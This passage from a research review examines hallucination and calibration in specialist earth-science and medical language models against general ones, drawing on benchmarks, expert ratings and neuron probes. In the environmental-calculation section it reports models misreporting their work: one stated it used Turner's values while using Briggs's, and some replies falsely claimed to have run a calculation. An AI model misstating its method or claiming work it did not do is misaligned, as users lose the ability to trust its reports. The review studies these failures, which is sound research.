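Underline, a site that carries conference talks, lists the study as a poster at the language-technology conference EMNLP on 25 October 2026. No other team seems to have repeated it yet. The most similar study, the earlier *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), compared four science models with three general ones and found that the general models mostly did better. The models were not matched pairs, and the general group included much newer and stronger models.

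Herron and colleagues measured hallucination with two programs. One compared several answers to the same question and flagged those that contradicted each other. The other, a language model trained to detect hallucinations, compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the share of chemistry answers each program flagged.

| Model | Type | Contradicts its other answers | Fails comparison with reference |
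|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | General | 7% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 23% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Scout | General | 45% | 61% |
| FORGE-L | Science | 45% | 86% |
| Darwin 1.5 7B | Science | 50% | 73% |
| SciGLM 6B | Science | 51% | 73% |
| Galactica 120B | Science | 54% | 68% |

Both programs rank o4-mini best but disagree about most of the other models. One ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet second best and the other ranks it worst, with a rate of 91%. That rate is hard to believe, since GPT-4o gave its chemistry answers the second-highest marks. The detector may have flagged correct details that the reference answer didn't mention. Checking claims against a single survey paper has the same weakness.

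A later comparison, in finance, is closer in design. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tests a base model and two versions tuned on financial material on 240 cases. Both tuned versions hallucinated substantially more often than the base model, whether the errors were easy or hard to detect. This is in line with the conclusion of Abu Ahmad and colleagues, but the study concerns false numbers in finance and does not test their claims about science.

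## Earth-science models and their tests

Apart from SciFactCheck's indirect results, evidence about specialist earth-science models comes mainly from exams and expert ratings that the models' developers organised. Independent testers have mostly studied general models.

### K2 and GeoGalactica

K2's developers tested it on GeoBench, which they assembled from about 180 multiple-choice questions in China's postgraduate entrance exam and 1,395 in the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take. The option letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. This method always produces an answer, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would have declined to give one.

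Much the same team then built a larger model, described in *GeoGalactica* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024). They started from Galactica, a 30-billion-parameter Meta model trained on scientific literature. They continued its pretraining on 65 billion tokens of geoscience text, about twelve times as many as K2's, then tuned it on general instructions and about a million geoscience pairs. The table gives accuracy on GeoBench.

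| Model | Postgraduate exam | AP exams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.1% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA-7B → K2 | 21.6% → 39.9% | 27.6% → 29.3% |
| Galactica 30B → GeoGalactica | 41.2% → 46.6% | 38.5% → 36.9% |
| Galactica 30B → general instruction tuning only | 41.2% → 42.6% | 38.5% → 44.1% |
| ChatGPT | 48.8% | 20.0% |

Both specialist models improved on the postgraduate exam, K2 by about 33 questions and GeoGalactica by about ten. On the AP exams, K2 hardly improved and GeoGalactica scored slightly lower, while general tuning alone raised Galactica's score by almost six points. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on research papers left their model without enough basic knowledge. The AP figures need some caution, because ChatGPT scored no better than guessing on those exams despite leading on the harder postgraduate exam. This probably reflects a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

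Ten geoscience researchers also rated answers to 50 open questions from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Deng and colleagues report average correctness scores of 2.04 for LLaMA-7B, 1.89 after continued pretraining and 2.13 for the finished K2. The drop and recovery fit their view that tuning mostly teaches a model to express knowledge it has already stored. But the differences are small for 50 questions, and an average near 2 could mean that every answer was acceptable or that half were good and half poor.

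Ten evaluators compared GeoGalactica with five chatbots but not with its base model. Its total score for correctness on 20 definitions was 361, behind Alibaba's Qianwen (435) and just ahead of ChatGPT (351). If all ten evaluators rated every answer, its average was 1.8, where 1 meant incorrect and 2 meant possibly right. The rating combined whether the information was correct with whether the answer convinced the evaluator, so it is a poor measure of confident errors, which can be convincing.

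### EVE's training recipe

Atrio and colleagues built EVE, the European Space Agency model from April 2026, using 5.3 billion tokens of text on earth science and satellite observation from 172 sources. They considered this too little for a separate stage of continued pretraining. In early trials, they also found that the high learning rates a model needs to absorb facts made it worse at following instructions. They therefore trained all 24 billion parameters of Mistral Small 3.2 on long texts and instruction pairs together, at a learning rate between those typically used for continued pretraining and instruction tuning.

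The mix came to about 33.5 billion tokens. The table gives each part's share of the total.

| Type of training data | Earth science | General replay data |
|---|---|---|
| Long texts | 15% | 15% |
| Instructions and responses | 28% | 42% |
| Total | 43% | 57% |

More than half of the training mix was replay data, because a larger share of earth-science data raised scores on specialist tests but lowered them on general tests, especially of tool use and structured reasoning.

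Language models wrote most of the earth-science material from the collected documents, and other models filtered it for quality. Mistral Small, the base model, rewrote many of the long texts to concentrate the facts. Atrio and colleagues chose it so that the wording would stay close to what it would naturally produce, even though the facts could still be new to it.

Most of the earth-science pairs include a passage along with the question, which trains the model to take its answer from a text. The category without passages makes up only 2.6% of the instruction data, or less than 2% of the whole mix. The medical flashcards that lowered Qwen's scores on the Med-HALT hallucination test instead trained it to answer from memory. EVE's recipe could therefore be less likely to teach guessing, but no experiment has varied the use of passages.

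Different mixes produced different trade-offs between specialist and general ability, so Atrio and colleagues merged models from ten training runs by averaging each parameter across them. They also tried LoRA and methods that penalise changes to the model, but found that replay data and merging gave the best balance.

### EVE compared with its base model

Atrio and colleagues tested EVE and Mistral Small 3.2, a matched pair, on questions about earth science and satellite observation. All scores are out of 100.

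| Test | Items | Mistral Small 3.2 | EVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one right option | 1,261 | 83.51 | 96.35 |
| Multiple choice, several right options | 431 | 70.30 | 77.73 |
| Open questions | 1,257 | 91.78 | 96.40 |
| Open questions with supporting passages | 418 | 71.93 | 78.28 |
| Detecting hallucinated answers | 2,326 | 82.19 | 84.70 |

Mistral Small missed 208 single-answer questions and EVE missed 46, a drop of more than three-quarters. This is some of the best evidence that specialist training can reduce errors, at least when a model has to choose an answer.

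Some of the gain may not come from new knowledge. On questions with several right options, Mistral Small beat Google's Gemma 3 27B by almost 13 points, but on the apparently easier single-answer questions it scored about four points lower. It may have lost those points for a reason other than a lack of knowledge, such as the format of its replies, which tuning could easily correct.

EVE kept its general abilities. Its average score on general tests rose from 72.2 to 74.0, though half of the test categories were private to Mistral. Scores fell slightly on two tests of factual knowledge, Natural Questions (33.9 to 33.5) and TriviaQA (78.8 to 78.1). These drops may be due to chance.

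The same team built EVE and the benchmark. People and language models drafted the questions, and 25 earth-science experts reviewed and refined them, which should have removed many bad items. But developers tend to write questions on the topics they consider important and collect training texts on the same topics, so an outside team might have chosen questions that suited EVE less well.

Atrio and colleagues did check for another bias. Some of the four language models that marked the open answers came from the same families as the models that wrote EVE's training data, so two judges from other families marked the answers again.

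| Judge | Open questions: Mistral Small → EVE | With supporting passages: Mistral Small → EVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 91.78 → 96.40 | 71.93 → 78.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.76 → 83.19 | 57.21 → 61.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.04 → 90.19 | 60.28 → 72.44 |

The new judges were much stricter but also found EVE better, so bias towards EVE in the original panel does not explain the gain. The size of the advantage is less certain, because when the original judges directly compared two answers to the same open question, they preferred EVE's only 51.7% of the time, counting ties as half.

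The marking instructions for open answers penalize confident errors more than vagueness. On a scale from 0 to 5, an answer with a major factual error gets 0 or 1, and a vague one gets 2. However, an answer that misreads a technical abbreviation, such as taking "EO" to mean essential oils instead of Earth observation, gets the same low mark as one with a major factual error. An average score also doesn't show how many answers contained major errors, or whether EVE declined to answer more or less often than Mistral Small.

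### Spotting a false answer

The detection test gives a model a question and an answer, and asks whether the answer contains a hallucination. Half of the answers do. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that really are false) and recall (the share of false answers that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If F1 is calculated for the hallucinated answers, a program that labeled every answer "hallucinated" would score 66.7, with 50% precision and 100% recall. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored slightly lower, at 66.1. EVE scored 84.70, well above that baseline but only 2.5 points above Mistral Small. Two general models from OpenAI, GPT-5 nano and GPT OSS, scored about 90.

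As with HaluEval, a model could become better at detecting false claims without writing fewer of them. In the radar example, the marked answer claims that radar cannot work at night, and a model that has learned the correct fact can detect the error. A model's own mistakes, however, may come from wrong facts it has learned, in which case it is likely to miss them when it checks its answer.

Detection still matters for EVE because the complete system uses the model to check its own replies. The process has several steps:

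1. EVE labels its draft as hallucinated or not and gives a reason. If it finds no problem, the draft goes to the user.
2. If it flags the draft, the system uses the reason to write a new search and fetches more documents.
3. EVE revises the draft with the old and new evidence.
4. It ranks the original and revised answers by how well the evidence supports them, and the system sends the better one.

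False answers should be much rarer in use than in the balanced test, so a larger share of EVE's flags would be false alarms. Suppose EVE's precision and recall on the test are both 84.7%, and 100 of 1,000 real answers contain a falsehood. At the same error rates, EVE would catch about 85 of the false answers and miss 15, but it would also flag about 138 of the 900 accurate ones. The final ranking limits the harm because the system can still choose the original answer. Atrio and colleagues do not report how many false statements the whole process removes.

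### Retrieval and the 350-user pilot

The system searches about 365,000 documents, split into passages of roughly 512 words. One program finds passages similar in meaning to the question, and a second reorders them. With the developers' chosen settings, the top ten results included at least one relevant passage for 65% of test queries. Another of the developers' measures suggests that the search found 85% of the relevant text. These figures conflict if both are based on the same definition of relevance, because a search that finds nothing relevant for 35% of queries could not find 85% of the relevant text on average. The true rate of failed searches is therefore unclear.

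The pilot ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with 350 participants, of whom 61% described themselves as expert in or very familiar with Earth observation. They sent 2,622 messages, an average of about 7.5 each. Monthly messages fell from 943 at the start to 68 at the end, which Atrio and colleagues consider normal for a trial that invited people to explore. In a sample of 245 messages from late in the pilot, the language model responded successfully to 188.

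Participants liked the idea of a specialist assistant, but the pilot showed weaknesses in knowledge coverage, factual reliability and how people interacted with the system. The developers describe its operational maturity as limited. The findings include no error rate, so they don't show how often users received false answers or whether the checking process caught them.

### Questions drawn from research papers

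General models also have trouble with specialised earth science. *EarthSE* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to write questions from about 100,000 papers on the atmosphere, water, ice, rocks and living things. One set has 4,133 questions across 114 subfields, and a harder set comes from papers in high-impact journals. The paper tested eleven general models on both sets, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7. The table gives their average accuracy.

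| Question format | Broad set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 89.5% | 54.4% |
| True or false | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Fill in the blank | 14.5% | 11.1% |

Accuracy was very low when models had to supply a term or number themselves. Giving GPT-4o the first three steps of the reasoning as a hint raised its score on hard fill-in questions from 18.4% to 55.6%.

Many of the apparent errors on EarthSE came from the marking. In *EarthVerse*, Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) retested it with the newer GPT-5.5, whose accuracy on fill-in questions rose from 20.3% to 61.9% after they corrected the form and level of detail expected in the answers. This correction removed more than half of the apparent errors, so a count of hallucinations based on the original marking would have been far too high.

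EarthSE's free-response test has the opposite weakness, because it can reward unsupported detail. GPT-4 chose the better of each model's answer and a reference answer. On the broad set, xAI's Grok-3 won 98.7% of these comparisons and Claude 3.5 won 12.1%, although their answers were about equally similar in meaning to the references. Xu and colleagues attribute Claude's low score to overly general answers. Such answers may be less useful, but they also contain fewer claims that could be false.

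### Hidden failures in environmental calculations

Earth scientists often need a number, such as the concentration of a pollutant downwind of a chimney, and a wrong number can't be recognized just by looking at it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces AtmosCoder-Bench to examine how models reach such numbers. The benchmark has 436 problems from 13 textbooks on the atmosphere and environment. For each problem, the model must write a short program, which the testers run. Every quantity the program returns must be within 5% of the reference value.

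Across 16 configurations of nine general models, accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Two versions of ClimateGPT, a specialist climate model, scored between 0.8% and 3.1%. They did better when they could answer in prose, so writing code was part of their problem. Ran and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to ClimateGPT's weak base models, so we can't use them to judge the effect of climate training.

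The researchers also measured how much answer options help. They took 670 multiple-choice calculation problems from an earlier benchmark and gave them to models with and without the options. A correction for guessing removes the marks a model would get by chance among four options:

corrected score = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

Without the options, the table allows an error of up to 20%, so near misses count as right.

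| Model | Chose the right option | Corrected for guessing | Calculated the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

A gap of 12 to 27 points remained after the researchers removed problems with faulty answer keys. In many cases a model calculated a wrong value and then chose the nearest option, sometimes after writing that its result was not on the list. EVE's largest gain over Mistral Small was on multiple-choice questions, so the gain might be smaller if both models had to produce the answers themselves.

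Many of the failures did not come from missing knowledge. The researchers made 67 trap problems by changing one condition in each original problem so that the usual method no longer applied. They counted failures on traps whose original version the model could solve. The rate ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine configurations to 3% for the strongest. In the clearest case, seven of the nine returned exactly the wrong values the researchers had predicted the usual method would give.

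Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. On an ordinary problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value. A developer who used a majority vote of models to write answer keys or training data would have recorded that value as correct.

One problem is to calculate how pollution spreads on a totally overcast night, using Turner's published values. The air near the ground is usually stable on clear nights, but thick cloud slows the cooling and keeps conditions neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not account for the cloud and assumed stable air. GPT-5.5 got the conditions right but used Briggs's values while stating that it had used Turner's, so a reader could not have found the error by checking only the description of the method.

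A version of Qwen 3.5 also used Briggs, and it altered the formula. For sideways spread at distance *x* in metres, Briggs gives

spread = 0.08 × *x* ÷ √(1 + 0.0001 × *x*)

The model instead calculated 0.08 × *x*^0.9. At 1,000 metres, the correct formula gives 76 metres and the model's version gives 40. Only 2 of 48 runs solved the problem.

Ran and colleagues also looked for replies that falsely claimed to have run a calculation. They confirmed ten, eight from ClimateGPT and two from the general model Qwen 3.6 27B, and found none in the frontier models. The search relied on telltale wording, so it may have missed others. Without the same check on ClimateGPT's base models, its high share is not evidence that climate training encourages fabrication.

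More training on climate facts might not prevent errors like these, because the model often had the relevant rule but did not apply it. The faulty clinical reasoning that physicians found in Kim and colleagues' study followed the same pattern.

### Agents that choose the right tools and report the wrong number

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search programs, databases and code. Retrieving real data should make an agent less reliant on memory, but it also creates new ways to make mistakes. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 403 tasks involving weather records, satellite images, maps and simulators of crops, traffic or buildings, and scored the agents' process and final values separately.

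A final value counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance set for that quantity. The researchers also give partial credit, which halves with each further tolerance-width of error. If the true rainfall is 100 millimetres and the tolerance is 5, an answer of 104 gets full credit, 110 gets half and 120 gets an eighth.

| Model | Tool-use score (out of 100) | Final values within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
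| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 22.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 21.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41.8 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 40.0 | 5.9% |

Gemma used tools almost as well as GPT-5.5 but produced less than a fifth as many acceptable values. A common problem in failed tasks was giving a tool the wrong settings, such as the wrong place, dates or variable. The tool then returns a real measurement of the wrong thing, which may be harder to notice than an invented number.

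Some of these failures are not confident errors, because a missing or unreadable value also scores zero. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failed tasks, 85% had a wrong or missing answer format. Nguyen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 used simulators in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 tool calls, although one of the three groups of tasks depends on simulation.

EarthVerse tests newer agents on 405 investigations of real disasters, each with a folder of evidence. One investigation asks the agent to analyse the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, which requires noticing that one temperature record is hourly and another is a coarser summary. The average investigation has 27 separately marked parts. Claude Fable 5 got 84.7% of the parts right on average, but it reached 95% in only 26% of investigations. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% most often, in 35% of investigations.

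If Fable 5's errors were spread evenly and independently, it would reach that standard in only about 7% of investigations with 27 parts. Its errors must therefore cluster, with few in some reports and many in others. Users would benefit from a warning about the reports with many errors, but the scores do not measure whether agents give one.

The test includes two specialist models, GeoGPT and GeohazardGPT. GeoGPT got 24% of the parts right and reached the 95% standard in one investigation, while GeohazardGPT got 30% right and reached the standard in two. According to Cui and colleagues, the models are weak at choosing sources, revising conclusions and stopping at the right point, rather than at recognising terms and processes. Telling an agent which files were relevant raised its overall score from 66 to 81, while giving it a list of useful tools added only two points. Finding the right evidence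 seems to be a large part of the difficulty, and training on earth-science questions and answers gives a model little practice in it.

### Confidence in climate statements

None of these studies counts confident errors in both a specialist model and its base model. EarthSE and TerraBench test general models, while AtmosCoder-Bench and EarthVerse compare specialist models with unrelated general ones. The K2, GeoGalactica and EVE studies include base models, but their tests either score abstentions together with wrong answers or don't allow abstention. EVE and its base model, Mistral Small, would be a good pair for counting these errors, because EVE was designed for open release and its developers have already written more than 1,200 open-ended questions.

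Researchers can also use climate reports to test whether a model's confidence matches the evidence. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, label many findings with one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. A tester could remove the label from a finding and ask a specialist model and its base model to supply it. A model that rated most medium-confidence findings as high would be overstating their certainty, even if every finding it repeated was in the report.

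The reports are public, so a model may have memorized the labels. Rewording the findings, or using a report published after the model's training ended, would reduce that problem. A high score would still show only that the model can identify how confident experts are in a finding. The model could still state a low-confidence finding without a caveat when answering an ordinary question, so testers would need to examine those answers too.

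## Whether models know when they are wrong

An error does less harm if something warns the reader to check the answer. If a model wrongly recommends tetracycline for a pregnant woman, a warning could come from its stated confidence (the figure it writes when asked how sure it is) or from the answer probability (the probability it calculates for "tetracycline", or for that option's letter, as it writes). A separate program could also search the model's internal activity, the values of its neurons, for signs of an error.

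To be useful, a model's confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration error does not measure this, so researchers also use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

### Confidence that models state

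*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, which brought the total to 1,965. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table shows six of the models.

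| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama OpenBio (medical) | 59.2% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Llama-3-70B had the largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, about six points. Even that gap would be of little use to a doctor, because the model's confidence varied by more than 20 points within each group. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

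Newer models are more accurate, but their confidence can still be uninformative. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 MedMCQA questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after every answer. Calibration error ranged from 6.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o.

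Gemini 2.5 answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 9.4 points. If its stated confidence had been 100% on every answer, its calibration error would have equaled its share of wrong answers, 9.6%. Boie and colleagues describe Gemini as overconfident, so its stated confidence was probably near 100% on almost every answer. Its calibration error looks moderate only because it made few mistakes, and its stated confidence would hardly have helped anyone find them.

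Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average error of 4.1 points for skin conditions and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Some of that spread is chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions, and some may reflect differences in difficulty, which the researchers did not control for. Still, a single figure for all of medicine can hide specialties where a model's confidence is much less reliable.

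In 2025, Griot and colleagues introduced MetaMedQA to test metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge. Ordinary exam questions always have a right option, but MetaMedQA also includes altered and unanswerable questions. The team argued that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis using GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5 on 1,373 items, treats this conclusion as too broad. It separates four abilities: giving right answers higher confidence, noticing that the right option is missing, recognising that a question has no known answer, and abstaining.

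A model may have some of these abilities and lack others, so testing one can miss damage to another. Tuning Qwen on medical flashcards affected some of these abilities more than others.

### Calibration before and after specialist training

Few studies have measured calibration in both a specialist model and its base model. The closest for medical tuning is *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), which compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, its medically tuned counterpart. The study estimated each model's confidence from the scores it gave to the answer letters.

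In one test, the models had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. UltraMedical was right on 74.1% of 1,495 questions and the general model on 76.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other, they had to identify whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. UltraMedical scored 53.1% on 2,990 items and the general model scored 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

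Keng and Sun found UltraMedical more overconfident on both tests. On jargon items that only one model got wrong, they measured the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no". It averaged 3.04 for UltraMedical's errors and 1.64 for the general model's. The formula

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

turns these averages into probabilities of about 95% and 84% for the wrong answer. By this measure, the tuned model's errors were more confident.

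However, 367 of UltraMedical's 368 errors in this comparison were ordinary words, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", that it called jargon, and the answer key is questionable. Experts had originally marked all the terms as words that people with a seventh-grade education might not understand. Keng and Sun then used a program to relabel about a quarter of them as ordinary, because their medical meaning was close to a non-medical dictionary definition. Some of UltraMedical's confident errors may therefore match the experts' original judgement. Keng and Sun also acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of medical tuning, because UltraMedical's training differed in other ways.

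The results from Omar and colleagues allow a rougher comparison. Llama-3-70B's average confidence was 57.3%, six points below its accuracy. Llama OpenBio, a medical model from the same family, averaged 77.9%, 19 points above its accuracy. The medical model was less accurate and much more confident. But Omar and colleagues do not say which model it was built from, so Llama-3-70B may not be its base model.

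Comparisons between groups can mislead, as they do with medical models that answer questions about images. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to state their confidence on 1,179 such questions.

| Model | Type | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.3 points | 49.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7 points | 56.4% |
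| Molmo | General | 27.7 points | 51.9% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, trained by reinforcement learning | 25.6 points | 49.6% |

Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration, because LLaVA-Med had the highest calibration error. But the other medical model had the lowest, and no model was compared with its own base model. LLaVA-Med's larger error could also reflect lower accuracy at the same level of confidence. The AUROC results are more worrying, because all four models' stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

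*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 true-or-false questions built from a large medical database. The medical models Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B were better calibrated than four small general models, although Meditron was overconfident in the middle of its range. Medical training may not explain the difference, because the study did not test the medical models' own base models, and three of the general models were smaller than either medical one. In the seven science-tuned pairs in SciFactCheck, answer probability fell in the smaller pairs and rose in the larger ones, so these results do not establish whether domain tuning improves calibration.

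### How familiar facts inflate confidence

Controlled tuning shows one way training can make a model overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted training questions into known and unknown by whether a model could already answer them correctly, using much the same method as Gekhman and colleagues. They then trained Llama3-8B on sets of equal size with different shares of known and unknown questions.

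Calibration was worse when training included more known facts, meaning those the model could already recall. On a set of elementary science questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence continued to increase because the model kept training on answers it could already give. Its confidence eventually exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown facts, confidence and accuracy rose together, and the AUROC was 85%, compared with 77% for known facts. The researchers found the same calibration pattern when they tuned the model on MedMCQA questions without the answer options.

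Choosing familiar training examples, as Zhong and colleagues did, helps a model keep its old knowledge, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make the model more confident in its remaining errors. Those results compare different training sets, so they do not show whether every kind of tuning makes calibration worse than it was before tuning.

Wang and colleagues propose training on both facts the model already knows and facts it doesn't, but penalizing overconfidence only on the known ones. Their method, CogCalib, treats an example as known if the model gives the example's answer a high enough probability. They tested three versions of the penalty when tuning on MedMCQA. On a separate set of health questions, calibration error fell from 16.5 points under ordinary tuning to between 7.9 and 9.4, while accuracy changed by no more than two points. Developers can therefore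 reduce overconfidence by changing how they tune a model, with little loss of accuracy.

### Predicting errors from neurons

In *Readable but Not Controllable* (July 2026), Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues examined whether a model's neurons reveal its errors and whether altering those neurons can prevent the errors. They tested three medical models, BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B, and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each answered about 21,000 questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and two versions of PubMedQA. The researchers counted wrong answers as hallucinations.

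For every answer, the researchers recorded the activity of the 11,000 to 14,000 neurons in one feed-forward layer. They then trained a probe, which multiplies each neuron's value by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong. They repeated this for each layer and reported the best layer's results on questions left out of the probe's training.

The table gives the AUROC for the probe and for answer probability. The last column, calculated from the published error counts, shows how well someone could predict errors from the question set alone.

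| Model | Wrong answers | Probe | Answer probability | Question set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 45% | 81% | 74% | 72% |
| Meditron-7B | 56% | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57% | 77% | 27% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21% | 86% | 76% | 67% |

Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that hallucination is reliably detectable, but most of the apparent success with Meditron and PMC-LLaMA could come from recognising the type of question. Meditron, for example, was wrong on 74% of MedQA questions and only 5% of those in the larger PubMedQA set, so a probe that only distinguished the two datasets would appear to predict errors well. PMC-LLaMA's 27% means its wrong answers usually had a higher probability than its right ones. Mixing question types may also explain this.

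Results within a single exam set avoid this problem. These come from a probe that reads the neurons at the first generated token.

| Model | MedMCQA: accuracy | MedMCQA: AUROC | MedQA: accuracy | MedQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 39% | 71% | 43% | 65% |
| Meditron-7B | 29% | 58% | 26% | 56% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 29% | 55% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78% | 85% | 71% | 78% |

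The general model had a clear internal signal of whether its answers were correct, BioMistral had a weaker one, and Meditron and PMC-LLaMA had almost none. These results don't show that medical training destroyed the signal, because Meditron and PMC-LLaMA scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that is guessing has no internal signal of which guesses are correct. The four models were also built on different base models, so neither their error rates nor their AUROCs isolate the effect of medical training. The three medical models were trained mainly on articles, so they provide even weaker evidence about question-and-answer tuning.

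The signal was spread across many neurons. A probe using 500 randomly chosen neurons performed almost as well as the best probe (80.7% versus 80.8% AUROC for BioMistral). The most informative neurons changed almost completely from one position in the text to the next, although the overall pattern of activity stayed similar.

The researchers then changed the activity of the neurons linked to errors while the model answered questions set aside for this test. They also shifted the layer's activity, either along the main pattern that separated right answers from wrong ones or along the average difference between the two. As a control, they altered random neurons.

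Altering the selected neurons did not reliably correct the answers. It changed the output by 0.012 on the study's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger changes did not improve accuracy. Across 16 combinations of model and question set, targeted changes never did significantly better than the controls. Some sets contained too few errors for a fair test, but the result was the same on sets with many errors. The researchers altered only one layer at a time, so changes across several layers might work better.

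A probe can detect that a model is unsure without finding any stored fact that would correct the answer. If a model has a simple bias, changing the components that cause it can improve accuracy. Keng and Sun reduced the influence of components that pushed UltraMedical towards calling a word jargon, and its accuracy on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1%.

### Whether doubt survives tuning and reaches the user

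To test whether tuning removes an internal signal, researchers need to probe the same model before and after tuning. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. After tuning, the model was much less likely to decline unanswerable questions. But a probe trained on the original model could still separate sensible questions from ones with a false premise when applied to the tuned model. The model's refusals also recovered substantially after only 60 steps of further training, which suggests that tuning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

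This suggests that tuning mainly stops a model from expressing doubt. The evidence is limited, though, because recognising a false premise differs from recognising one's own mistake about a real drug, and a probe might pick up on the odd wording of false-premise questions.

Shi and colleagues also tuned the model on MedMCQA, then restored some neurons to their earlier values. They chose neurons that mattered for refusals, mattered little for the medical task and had changed a lot in tuning. The model's refusal rate had been 21 points higher for questions about invented concepts than for answerable ones, and the repair raised this difference to 40 points with no loss of medical accuracy. But on questions with a false premise, the difference shrank slightly, from 29 points to 26. The repair seems to have restored some useful caution, but they did not run the probe test on the medically tuned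 model.

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), such training improved GPT-4.1-mini's calibration and its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The gains extended to fields outside the training data, including medicine, as tested on MetaMedQA, while accuracy stayed about the same. Fine-tuning therefore need not make stated confidence worse if it rewards accurate confidence reports as well as right answers.

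Correcting a model's stated confidence afterwards is easier, but it helps less than the calibration scores suggest. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), rescaling the stated confidence of models with seven or eight billion parameters cut calibration error from 24.3 points to about 3 on medical image questions with fixed options. If a model is right on 60% of the answers for which it states 90% confidence, rescaling changes the 90% to 60%. This brings stated confidence closer to accuracy on average, but it cannot rank a right answer above a wrong one that started with the same or higher confidence.

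Du and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-Med express more uncertainty by warning it that it would be punished for confident errors, challenging its answers, and having another language model judge the exchange. Calibration error fell from 44.3 to 26.2 points, but the AUROC rose only from 49.5% to 55.1%. Most of the improvement in calibration apparently came from lower confidence overall.

A patient using a chatbot normally sees only one of these signals, the confidence expressed in the reply. Answer probabilities and neuron activity reach the user only if a developer builds them into the product, and outsiders can't read the neurons of a closed model. A warning system built on these signals would also produce false alarms. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of Llama-3.1's errors, the probe by Vankadaru and colleagues would flag about 450 of every 1,000 answers, of which about 187 would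 be wrong and 265 right.

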